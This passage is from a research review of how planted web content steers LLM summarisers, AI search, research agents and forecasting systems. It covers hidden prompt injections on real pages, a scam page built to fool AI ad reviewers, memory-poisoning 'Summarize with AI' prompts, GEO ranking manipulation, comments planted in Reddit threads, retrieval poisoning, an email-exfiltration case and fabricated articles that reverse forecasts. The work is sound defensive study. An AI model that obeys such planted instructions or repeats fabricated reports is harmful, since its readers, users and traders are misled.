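| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Many hidden instructions come from a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their text. An owner who doesn't want a page in a training set may add a request for random numbers, hoping to spoil the data. Employers put instructions in job advertisements so that machine-written applications will contain a telltale phrase. One writer asks for the word "cabbage" to be repeated five million times. Any of these could still disrupt a news summariser, even though nobody intended to mislead its readers.

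The 1,521 promotional instructions most closely resemble the attacks that threaten a news pipeline. They include 1,040 that praise a product or other content and 502 that demand a positive review. Some declare a page the authoritative source on its subject and tell the model to distrust all others. If an LLM followed such an instruction while comparing several reports, that page could outweigh the rest, no matter how many independent reporters had contradicted it.

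These counts are a lower bound because the search could find only English phrases that the researchers already knew. It would miss a polite request to mention one company first, text in an image, or a page that sends the instruction only to AI crawlers. The search method also affects one of the paper's main findings, that 99% of the instructions try to override the model's task, because the researchers searched largely for override phrases.

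Google searched Common Crawl too and published its findings in April 2026. It used phrase matching, then had Gemini judge whether each passage belonged in the article, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, and businesses trying to get assistants to recommend them. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Some site owners only wanted summaries to include useful context. The few attempts to steal data looked more like experiments than serious attacks.

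Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and Acharya point out that Google didn't publish an estimate of how common injections are. Without the underlying numbers, it is hard to tell whether the increase came from many new attacks or from a few very active website owners.

### Scams, self-promotion and "Summarize with AI"

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a scam page selling "military glasses". The page's code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, disguised in different ways in case a filter caught some of them. A script assembled part of the text after the page had loaded, so software that read just the original file would have missed that part. Unit 42 calls this the first reported case of its kind, but knows of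 no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad reviewer.

Its other examples include a site that impersonates a betting company and claims in its footer to be the only trusted source, and a Costa Rican spa's page with a hidden request for favourable reviews. Unit 42 found that the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and Acharya could confirm only 236 visible instructions in their whole collection. The two studies used different samples, and Unit 42's data came from its own monitoring of web traffic. Even so, Unit 42's figure suggests that removing invisible text would leave many injected instructions in place.

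In April, Forcepoint published ten more live cases in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. In one, a hidden paragraph contained instructions for AI systems to credit the site's author by name in any summary, steer readers towards the author's consulting services, and repeat the word "cows". Another page, with an instruction to send its owner $5,000, appears in both Forcepoint's and Unit 42's lists, so striking examples may be fairly scarce.

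Sewani notes that articles warning about injection contain the same phrases as the injections. A news pipeline that filters out those phrases will also block reporting on injection. Unit 42's article begins with a note asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's chatbot with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies had added a sentence to that request, asking the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend them in future. This method works without the model reading a hidden instruction in the page. If the assistant keeps memories between conversations, one click could affect answers weeks later.

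Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in 60 days of links from email traffic. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Free software made the buttons easy to install. Each request arrives as part of the user's own message, so training a model to distrust instructions in web pages wouldn't necessarily help.

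Microsoft describes a hypothetical user who asks for the day's top stories and always gets one outlet's selection and framing, because a button once sent the assistant a prompt calling that outlet the most reliable. Microsoft found no actual case of this. The effect of such prompts varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot. It didn't publish a success rate.

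### Do models follow the instructions found on real pages?

Khodayari and Acharya chose 100 different instructions from their collection, each with the page it appeared on, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 runs. They read each result to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

The models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The three smallest models followed it in 4.2% of their runs, and the two closed commercial models, one of which was GPT-5.4, in 0.6%. The small models on plain text had the highest rate of any group, at 8%.

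| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot from a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers think plain text did worst because it removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. They also warn that the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because many of these inputs were too long for the model, which made the runs fail. But these failures explain little of the difference. Without the failed runs, the rate is still only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, compared with 3.9% for plain text.

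The plain-text rate may understate how often the instructions work when a model receives them. Removing markup normally also removes headers, comments and metadata, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the models in plain text. A browser also leaves out some hidden text when it creates a snapshot, so a low rate there could mean that the model recognised the instruction as suspicious or that it never received it.

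The closed models pointed out the injection in a quarter of their runs, and the small models in about one in twenty. In six runs, a model pointed out the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

### Why the results differ so much

The instruction worked every time in Gibney's test, in 16% to 29% of cases in Verma and Yadav's, and in 1.6% of Khodayari and Acharya's runs with instructions from real pages. All three tests used summarisation, so the task doesn't explain the difference. The format alone doesn't explain it either, since Verma and Yadav supplied full HTML and still had far more success than Khodayari and Acharya did with any format. The choice of models probably matters, but even the small models in Khodayari and Acharya's study followed only 4.2% of the instructions.

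The instructions themselves are the most likely explanation. Gibney's hidden text gave the summariser a plausible answer to the question it was already working on and a reason to disregard the visible answer. The pirate instruction changed the style of the summary but not the task. Most of the instructions on real pages were to abandon the summary and do something absurd, often in well-known wording. Developers have had years to train against that wording, and a request for random numbers in the middle of a shopping page is easy to recognise as out of place. Testing both kinds of instruction on the same pages with the same models would check this explanation.

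People who place instructions on websites also have little reason to improve them. A blogger who wants to annoy AI companies will probably never find out whether an instruction worked, whereas a security researcher keeps rewriting it until it does. Google expects attackers to put in more effort as AI systems become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

The low field rate therefore measures only crude instructions that a phrase search can find. It doesn't show how often a competent attacker would succeed, since their instruction might contain none of those phrases. The laboratory rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker, because the researchers chose the instruction and, in Gibney's case, a system with no defences. The success rate of a well-written instruction against a commercial news product with ordinary protections is probably between the field and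 laboratory rates, which is a wide range.

None of the crawls traced a hidden instruction on a public page to an altered news summary that someone read. That would be hard to do from a crawl, which shows only which pages contain instructions. Only the operators of AI products can see which of those pages their systems retrieved and what the systems then produced.

### When a rare page can matter

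Suppose a pipeline summarises 10,000 randomly chosen web pages a day. If one page in 124,000 contains an injected instruction, the pipeline would encounter one about every twelve days. If the model follows 1.6% of these instructions, it would follow one about every two years, or slightly less often. Accidental encounters are therefore a minor nuisance for most builders, and ordinary mistakes in summaries will be far more common.

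An attacker who wants to influence answers about Tarnbrook Valves needs only one page, since the search engine has few others on the topic, and doesn't have to rely on random encounters. If 1,000 people ask about the company and the page is in the context for half of them, a success rate of 3.9% would alter about 20 answers, and Verma and Yadav's rate of 29% would alter about 146.

Those are averages, and a single page may behave differently. The field study measured how many combinations of page, format and model led to a successful injection. The same combination will tend to give the same result each time, so most planted instructions would alter almost no answers, while a few would alter nearly all of them. An attacker can test different versions on the popular chatbots in advance and publish the one that works.

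Instructions also stay online for a long time. Khodayari and Acharya searched the Internet Archive for older copies of their Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. An instruction that fails today can succeed later if a pipeline's owner switches to a cheaper model or starts converting pages to plain text.

A hidden instruction that makes a summary leave something out is harder to detect than one that changes its style. Readers will notice a summary in pirate language, but they won't notice a missing product recall unless they already know about it. An operator who checks a sample of summaries for false statements will miss it too, because every sentence is true. To catch the omission, the operator would have to compare the summary with the visible article.

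A hidden instruction can do much more damage if the summariser can act as well as write. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on the AI assistant in the email program Superhuman. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction in one untrusted message caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to a form the attacker controlled. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw. A news summariser that had access to a client's files or could publish its own alerts would give an attacker similar opportunities.

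## How does planted text get retrieved and cited?

A planted page can change an answer only if the search step returns it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published pages of invented claims on the live web, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. They put 15 of the pages on new sites and didn't submit them to any search engine. None of the 135 answers about those pages' claims contained anything from the pages.

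Much of the early research skipped retrieval and studied only how to get the model to use a page, because a researcher can hand the page directly to the model.

### Writing for the model

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping or placing content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or repeat it. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues first formalized the technique in *GEO* (2023). They measured a page's visibility by its share of the answer, counting the words in sentences that cite it and giving more weight to sentences near the top. They tested nine ways of rewriting pages, such as adding statistics, quotations or citations, or using a more authoritative tone. The best method raised this measure by 41% and a score for subjective impression by 28%. On Perplexity, a commercial product, the best gains were 22% and 37%.

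Those are relative gains, so a 41% increase would take a page from 10% of an answer to about 14%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects the general claim that GEO increases visibility by 40%, because that figure is the maximum on one metric in one configuration. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that the original study gave no confidence intervals. In its own measurements of OpenAI's SearchGPT, the intervals for a site's share of citations were commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide, so a rise of a few points could easily be noise.

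*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) later automated the rewriting with a program called AutoGEO. The program compares pages that received a lot of space in an answer with pages that received little, uses an LLM to explain each difference, and merges the explanations into rules for rewriting. Rewriting pages by these rules improved the visibility measures by 36% on average. But each question came with five candidate documents, and the rewritten page always kept its place among them, so the experiment didn't test whether rewriting affects retrieval.

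In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested what they called preference manipulation, an attack on the model's choice between competing sources. They put 50 pages about invented products and news on their own website and asked Bing's and Perplexity's chat search to recommend something from it. When one camera's page contained a hidden instruction, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as a comparable one. When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon, Bing recommended it 34.0% of the time without the attack and 59.4% with it.

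Explicit instructions worked best on search engines, but addressing the chatbot by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. The same team manipulated the descriptions of plugins, add-ons that fetch information for a model. GPT-4 became two to eight times as likely to choose the manipulated news plugin as a competing one.

Nestaas and colleagues then had four products compete. Each owner gained by attacking, no matter how many rivals had already done so. But when several attacked, all of them received fewer recommendations than if nobody had, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and news publishers competing for citations would have the same incentive to attack.

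Most of these tests did not measure whether planted text would be retrieved, since the questions named the website to search. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, also started with an item that was already in the results. They gave four LLMs lists of ten products from Amazon's search and tried to promote the last product on each list. Without changes, that product never reached the top five, because the models largely kept the order of the search results. After the researchers added text refined over repeated trials, it ranked first 80.3% of the time.

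The promoted text doesn't have to be false. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied seven GEO methods to documents without changing their facts. Without a special defence, the attacks succeeded an average of 50.3% of the time across five LLMs. A partisan outlet could use this method to make an accurate but one-sided article dominate a news summary, and fact-checkers would find no errors in the article.

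### When the page also has to be found

Kim and colleagues tested ten rewriting strategies in their experimental pipeline. For each question, they chose a page that had reached the model, rewrote it without using the question, put it back in the index and ran the search again.

| What they rewrote | In the top 20 search results | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 50% |
| Body text, average of ten strategies | 53% | 47% |
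| Body text, AutoGEO | 37% | 39% |
| Titles, headings and other structural fields, average | 71% | 52% |

AutoGEO had improved visibility when the page's place was guaranteed, but it did worst when that place wasn't guaranteed. Its long rewrites diluted the words that people search for. Other strategies replaced those words altogether. One changed "eating" to "alimentary routines", which no longer matches a question about eating.

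The test probably exaggerates the harm. Every page started among the ten that reached the model, so rewriting could push a page out of that group but could not bring one in. The main experiment also used a retriever that matches words. With a retriever that compares meaning, AutoGEO's rewrites lowered the share of pages in the top 20 only from 68% to 66%.

Rewriting the structural fields brought many more pages into the search results but hardly changed how many the model cited. When Kim and colleagues asked the model to quote the passage behind each citation, most quotes came from the body text. To be cited, a fake news article therefore needs both a headline that matches the search and body text that answers the question.

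Laboratory pipelines still leave out much of what commercial engines do. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that publishes rewritten product pages on the live web and records how AI search products rank them.

### Old search spam and new search products

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the older practice of shaping pages so that search engines rank them higher, and "black-hat" SEO does this by breaking the engines' rules. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether black-hat SEO also works on search products built around LLMs.

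Researchers ran 11,800 search terms through Google and used classifiers to find pages among the top 50 results for each that used one of five tricks: mixing illicit promotion into copied legitimate text, showing search engines different content from what visitors saw, redirecting visitors from respected sites, repeating popular keywords, or belonging to link farms. They kept 200 examples of each trick and entered the 1,000 search terms into nine LLM search products, three times each.

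| Stage | Stopped, of the attacks that reached it | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | 15.7% | 843 |
| Retrieval | 98.2% | about 15 |
| Writing the answer | 85.2% | about 2 |

Together the three stages stopped 99.78% of the attacks, though not always by recognising them as spam. ChatGPT stopped three-quarters at the first stage by not searching the web. In about 70% of those cases it mistook the search term for a statement, and in the rest it refused for safety reasons. Three-fifths of the search terms concerned illegal or prohibited content, which is much more likely to cause a refusal than an ordinary news question.

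Many of these products also rewrite the user's question before they search. When Chen and colleagues entered the rewritten versions into Google, 98% did not return the original spam site. The researchers also tested only pages that had already succeeded on Google, which favored the newer products. An engine with a different index would probably return fewer of these pages even if its spam filter were no better.

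The team then tested techniques designed for LLMs. It built 450 sites in nine groups: one plain, one using an old trick, and seven using the new techniques. It asked seven systems to recommend products from those sites only. It measured each group's share of all appearances in the search results, so the figures don't show how often an attack would succeed on the open web. Pages divided into shorter paragraphs got at least twice the share of plain pages on five systems. Pages that included likely rewrites of the question did so on four, but plain pages did better on Perplexica.

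The ChatGPT and Gemini models in the study, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, are now old, and both refused to open any of the test sites. The study is good evidence that traditional spam transfers poorly to LLM search, but it can't show how today's products would handle pages written for them.

### Adding a comment to a page that agents already read

An attacker can avoid much of the ranking problem by adding text to a page that already ranks well. Many such pages contain user-generated content (UGC), text that the public posts on platforms such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this route at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*.

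One study tested whether a research agent's many searches keep leading to the same pages. It used 176 questions in 11 clusters, each asking about one topic in different words. The topics included how to cancel a Comcast subscription, which antivirus program to buy, and where to find good Mexican food. The study ran the questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using Google results and the small model GPT-4o mini.

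UGC made up 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of it came from Reddit in each case. To find the pages that came up repeatedly, the researchers calculated a recurrence score:

*ρ*(*u*; *Q*) = (1/|*Q*|) Σ 1[*u* ∈ *R*(*q*)]

Here *Q* is a cluster of questions, |*Q*| is the number of questions in it, and *R*(*q*) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question *q*. The bracket is 1 if page *u* is in that set and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the whole cluster. A Reddit thread retrieved for 12 of 16 questions scores 0.75.

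In at least 10 of the 11 question clusters, each agent retrieved the same page of user-generated content for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 differently worded product comparisons. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 of these recurring pages in common, so a comment planted on one of those pages could reach users of both.

The researchers used software called GEOSTORM to alter search results before the agent received them, and posted nothing online. GEOSTORM made a change only when a chosen page came up. It then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows under a result. In one run, Co-STORM recommended a fictitious restaurant called Sol Azteca alongside real ones in Austin and cited the Reddit thread whose snippet GEOSTORM had altered.

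Zhang and colleagues recorded exposure, meaning that the agent received the planted text, and two further outcomes. Citation means that the finished report cited that page. Mention means that the report named the invented product or business. No report named it without exposure, so the overall mention rate is a simple product:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

Co-STORM received the planted text in 60.6% of runs (exposure) and repeated the name in 50.6% of those runs (mention rate given exposure), or about 30.7% of all runs. The table shows the results when the researchers altered one page per cluster.

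| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Citation, given exposure | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Co-STORM repeated the name most often after receiving the planted text, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most susceptible agent. But STORM repeated the name in more runs overall, because it searches more widely and came across the altered page more often. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but those figures are the mention rates for only the runs in which the agent received the text. Across all runs, the mention rates range from 22% to 37%.

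Co-STORM's 100% citation rate given exposure is weak evidence about the model's judgement, because the program adds every snippet it receives to its store of sources. OmniThink first selects the passages most similar to each section's topic, which kept out some of the planted text.

Altering three pages per cluster instead of one raised exposure to between 66% and 88%, and overall mentions to between 33% and 46%. The researchers also gave the agents full Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, which made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved. Mention rates given exposure were still 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink, while overall mention rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%, respectively.

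Results also varied by topic. Exposure was zero or near zero for two clusters about supplements, where few UGC pages recurred. For advice on cryptocurrency investments, the agents often received the planted text but named the invented currency in no more than 30% of those runs. For alternatives to a roadside assistance club, STORM named the invented company every time. The researchers suspect the model responds more cautiously to an unknown currency than to an unknown towing service, but they didn't test this.

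After moderators of supplement forums reported this kind of spam, Zhang and colleagues asked Co-STORM a more varied set of 460 questions about supplements. The planted text reached Co-STORM in 99 runs (21.5%), and 46 of those runs produced reports recommending the invented compound (46.5% of exposed runs, 10% of all runs). The overall rate fell by two-thirds because the page came up less often. Once Co-STORM received the text, it was almost as likely as before to repeat it.

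Some features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers chose each page from records of what the agent had retrieved, whereas a real attacker would have to use ordinary searches to estimate which pages it would retrieve. Moderators also couldn't delete the planted comment, and a search engine couldn't miss it by failing to revisit the page. On the other hand, the researchers always put the text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

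It is more uncertain how commercial agents would respond, because the researchers couldn't intercept those agents' searches and wouldn't plant falsehoods on the live web. They could only count the sources the agents cited for the same 176 questions. UGC made up 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%) from Gemini's research agent and 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's. An attack through Reddit looks far more likely to work against Gemini, although OpenAI's agent may read UGC without citing it. Developers can block such platforms entirely, but that also removes genuine advice.

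### From shopping questions to news

The exposure formula also applies to news, but the Cornell Tech percentages don't carry over because almost all the questions were about products and services, where the same thread can remain useful for years and an attacker can find it in advance. An event that happened this morning has no established thread. Long-running stories are more like the shopping questions, since people keep asking about the same war or troubled bank, and the same Wikipedia article may keep coming up. Mochizuki and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that outsiders could easily alter 7–30% of the sources that three commercial models cited in agentic search.

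The effect of planted text also depends on the kind of answer. A list of restaurants can include one more without contradicting anything, but Tarnbrook Valves either has or hasn't filed for insolvency. If the pipeline retrieves both the planted claim and a denial, the model has to choose one or report both. The Cornell Tech experiment didn't test such conflicts.

The live test by Guerra and colleagues is closer to news. They invented 56 claims that had little or no existing coverage online and published a web page for each. Some attached a harmless falsehood to a real event, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They then asked three products about every claim, once each in a neutral, excited and sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31% used the page's content or linked to it, and the type of site made the biggest difference to this rate.

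| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site more than six years old | 78.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Generative engine optimization (GEO) features, such as statistics and a summary near the top, had no detectable effect. Only 10 of the 56 pages lacked them, so the test could have missed a small effect, but it ruled out a doubling of the odds of success. Good presentation makes little difference when hardly any other page covers the topic, because there is little competition. Someone planting false news would probably gain more from buying a defunct newspaper's domain than from improving the article's presentation.

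Of the five kinds of claim, those attached to recent events did best, with odds of success about 3.6 times the average. Guerra and colleagues call this the breaking-news strategy, but they collected the answers 25 days after publishing the pages, so the result applies to stories a few weeks old. In the first hours after an event, a planted page has fewer reliable reports to compete with, but it may not be indexed yet. Google took up to two days to index even the pages on the established site.

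Heavy news coverage may protect a topic from planted claims. The researchers attached one absurd claim to the Epstein files, which news organisations had covered intensively, and it appeared in only one of nine answers. One claim isn't enough to establish that heavy coverage has this effect.

The questions also included the invented claim or term, as if the user had already heard it. A typical question was why so many small aircraft at the airshow were red. Someone who asked for general news about the airshow might not have received the planted page, so the 31% applies to people following up a rumour.

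The products used or cited the planted page in 149 answers but expressed any doubt about it in only 40 of them. They expressed doubt in 41% of the answers to sceptical questions and 16% of the answers to neutral ones.

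## What happens when a system reads one fabricated news article?

A false report can get into a summary without a hidden instruction, because the model usually can't check it. Suppose a fake regional paper reports that Tarnbrook Valves filed for insolvency this morning. The model's training data was collected before then, so it would contain no record of the filing even if the report were true.

Models also tend to follow a retrieved passage when it contradicts something they did learn in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, cite earlier findings that models usually follow the retrieved text if it is coherent, and that its style and quantity affect how strongly they do so. In question answering, models could detect misleading evidence and still give the wrong answer. News products need models to follow retrieved text,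 because a summariser that relied on its training over today's reports would keep naming a chief executive who resigned last week.

### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied how few false texts an attacker needs to control the answers of a retrieval-augmented system. For the attack to work, the search step has to return the planted text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model has to give the attacker's answer when it reads that text (the generation condition). A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but supplies no answer, so they wrote a separate part for each condition and joined the two. The conditions correspond to exposure and to mention given exposure, the two factors in the Cornell Tech formula for research agents.

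In one study, researchers tried to make a system give answers chosen by an attacker, such as "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. They added five texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one test set. The attacker in that test couldn't query the retriever or the model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, and its attack still outperformed earlier ones.

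### An attacker who can only publish

Zhang and Stadie attacked forecasting systems, which search recent news, pass what they find to an LLM, and output a predicted stock return or a probability. Their attacker knows the question and wants to push the forecast in one direction, but can't see the model, its search queries or the results. The attacker can only publish one plausible article, containing no instructions to the model, where the news archive will collect it.

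Each archive held two weeks of real news from 2026, in 2,867 to 4,521 passages of about 220 words. None revealed what happened afterwards. The 183 stock questions asked, for example, how much a share would rise or fall over the next five days. Another 308 questions, about sports, politics and economic releases, came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems.

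For each question, an LLM that was not being tested wrote a news report about an invented event. The researchers searched the web for any sign that the event had happened, and one of them read every article they used. The stock articles contained no prices or forecasts, so the model being tested had to infer the effect on the stock.

The study used five models, each from a different company: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The simplest systems searched once and made one forecast. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two deployed systems from their published descriptions, replacing web search with the archive. The investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster has ten agents that search and forecast separately, and a supervisor that can replace their average if it is highly confident. xAI's Grok system averages eight independent forecasts.

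The main measure was reversal, the share of forecasts opposing the attacker that moved to the attacker's side:

reversal = P(sign(*y*₁) = *a* | sign(*y*₀) = −*a*)

Here *a* is the attacker's direction (+1 or −1), *y*₀ is the forecast without the article, and *y*₁ is the forecast with it. For yes/no questions, the side of 50% the forecast falls on replaces its sign. In one run, the Grok system forecast a 1.4% rise in Disney's shares over five days. After its search returned an article about an invented $2.5 billion fine, it forecast a 2.4% fall.

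The researchers first put the article at the top of the context, to measure what a system does once it has read it.

| | Stocks | Prediction markets |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing forecasts reversed, with the fabricated article | 82% | 74% |
| Opposing forecasts reversed, without it | 17% | 5% |
| All decisions changed by the fabricated article | 64% | 52% |
| All decisions changed by a genuine article in the same place | 22% | 17% |

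Depending on the model, one fabricated article reversed 75% to 97% of stock forecasts and 73% to 77% of forecasts on the market questions. Political forecasts were reversed most often (88%) and sports forecasts least often (51%), perhaps because one piece of team news seldom decides a match.

The genuine article had about a third of the effect, so adding a new document doesn't explain most of the change. But the comparison doesn't show whether the fabricated articles had more effect because they were false or because they were more relevant. An LLM had written each one to bear on a single question and push the forecast in one direction, whereas the genuine articles were recent news that the system hadn't retrieved. A true report of a $2.5 billion fine might well have moved the Disney forecast just as far, which would have been the correct response.

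The stock figure is probably also a little high because Zhang and Stadie kept only stock articles that had already moved a sixth model's forecast in the intended direction. They didn't apply this filter to the market questions, where the reversal rate was still 74%. A real attacker could run the same check before publishing.

### Doubts that don't affect the forecast

When the researchers showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models answered yes for 98% of the fabricated articles and 46% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if one passage in 1,000 were fabricated, only about one in 470 flagged passages would be fabricated. The models picked the right passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was fabricated, but a working news pipeline never has that information.

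The forecasting prompt warned that the evidence might be unreliable and asked the model to weigh it critically. In the simple system, 95% of the written explanations still gave the invented event as a reason for the forecast, and only 6% questioned whether it was real.

The AIA supervisor was better at noticing weak sourcing, remarking in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But its own forecast replaced the agents' average in only 10 of 300 runs, because the software requires high confidence for that. A rule giving less weight to single-source events would have put those remarks to use.

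### Whether the system finds the article

Next, the researchers added the article to the archive and let each system search as usual. The table shows how often the search found the article, and how many opposing forecasts reversed overall.

| | Single search: found | Reversed | AIA: found | Reversed | Grok: found | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
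| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

The single-search system reversed more stock forecasts than its exposure to the article can explain. Many stock forecasts are close to zero, and about 20% of those that opposed the article changed sign even when the article never reached the model. Chance therefore accounts for most of the single-search system's 33% reversal rate, while the article accounts for most of the AIA Forecaster's 33%.

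The deployed systems find the article so often because their agents search for the same company in many ways, and one of those searches is likely to match. Searching widely helps the systems forecast well but also exposes them to the fabricated article. An attacker can likewise make a match more likely by varying the article. In a single-search system, eight copies raised exposure only from 21% to 28%, while four versions that approached the event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%.

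The researchers counted a run as exposed if even one of its agents found the article, so a 90% rate doesn't mean that 90% of the individual forecasts used it. Each agent also read about 22 passages, compared with five in the simple system, so the article was a smaller part of what it read. This helps explain why reversal rates ranged from 22% to 74% when runs found the article nine times out of ten. Reversal rates also depended on the model. With the article forced into its context, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts when it ran on three cheaper models and 96% when it ran on Grok 4.20.

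The article could be unrealistically easy to find in an archive of a few thousand passages, since the web is far larger. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used a much larger collection, 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl's news archive, and their search still returned 84% of the planted articles. Their system ran six searches per question and took the top 20 results. Neither study used a commercial search engine, which would also consider a site's age and reputation. In Guerra and colleagues' tests on the live web, no content from new sites that they hadn't submitted to Google appeared in any answer.

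Lu and Zhang tested 500 resolved ForecastBench questions on small open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Of the forecasts that were not already on the attacker's side of 50%, one article per question moved 56% to that side, and ten articles moved 89%. However, these models are unsteady. About 12% of forecasts changed sides when the researchers reran the system, and five balanced articles on the topic pushed 30% of eligible forecasts towards "yes". The false claim in a single article may therefore account for between 26 and 44 of the 56 percentage points.

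Combining a stricter relevance filter with a more cautious prompt made ordinary forecasts more accurate but the attack more effective. The filter discarded genuine articles at a higher rate than planted ones because the planted articles addressed the question directly. When the collection contained five planted articles, they filled an average of 3.7 of the five places in the stricter system, compared with 4.1 of the ten in the looser one. In one case, the system raised its estimate of the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95% after reading five invented reports. A news pipeline that keeps only the most relevant passages about Tarnbrook Valves could fail in the same way.

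### Why average accuracy can hide the harm

Zhang and Stadie compared the stock forecasts with how the shares actually moved. The attacker's direction was right for 96 questions and wrong for 87, about what chance would produce.

| Attacker's direction | Right forecasts without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| Turned out right | 46% | 86% |
| Turned out wrong | 50% | 15% |
| All questions | 48% | 52% |

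The forecasts now mostly follow the attacker's guesses, so anyone who trades on them is making the attacker's bets. When the guess is wrong, which the attacker may not mind, the user is wrong 85% of the time. An operator who tracked only the overall score would see just a small improvement.

Attacks that push forecasts towards the correct outcome offset those that push them away from it only when the attacker is right about as often as the forecaster. In the questions that Lu and Zhang used, 15% of the events happened. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Pushing their more cautious system towards "yes" worsened its score from 0.18 to 0.43, which any monitoring would catch. Pushing it towards "no" left the score almost unchanged, at 0.177. Tracking accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to detect attacks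 that promote unlikely events, but a poor way to detect attacks on questions that could go either way.

### Two fabrications that disagree

An attacker might prefer to make a forecast useless. Zhang and Stadie put two fabricated articles in the context, one pointing up and one down, and expected the model to become cautious, but it became less cautious. The share of the simple system's forecasts on these questions that were too small to act on fell from 68% without either article to 31% with both. With both articles present, the forecast's direction matched the first article in 44% of cases, compared with 86% when that article appeared alone.

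The order of the articles sometimes decided the result. A forecast for Texas Instruments was +4.0% when an invented supply contract came first and −6.5% when an invented lawsuit did. On average, though, coming first made a difference of only about 9 percentage points, and the articles' content mattered more.

Of the 614 explanations the models wrote with both articles in view, 83% mentioned the contradiction, but none hedged on the direction. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told the models never to refuse a numeric answer. They could still have answered with a number near zero, or "flat", but seldom did.

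### Trading agents

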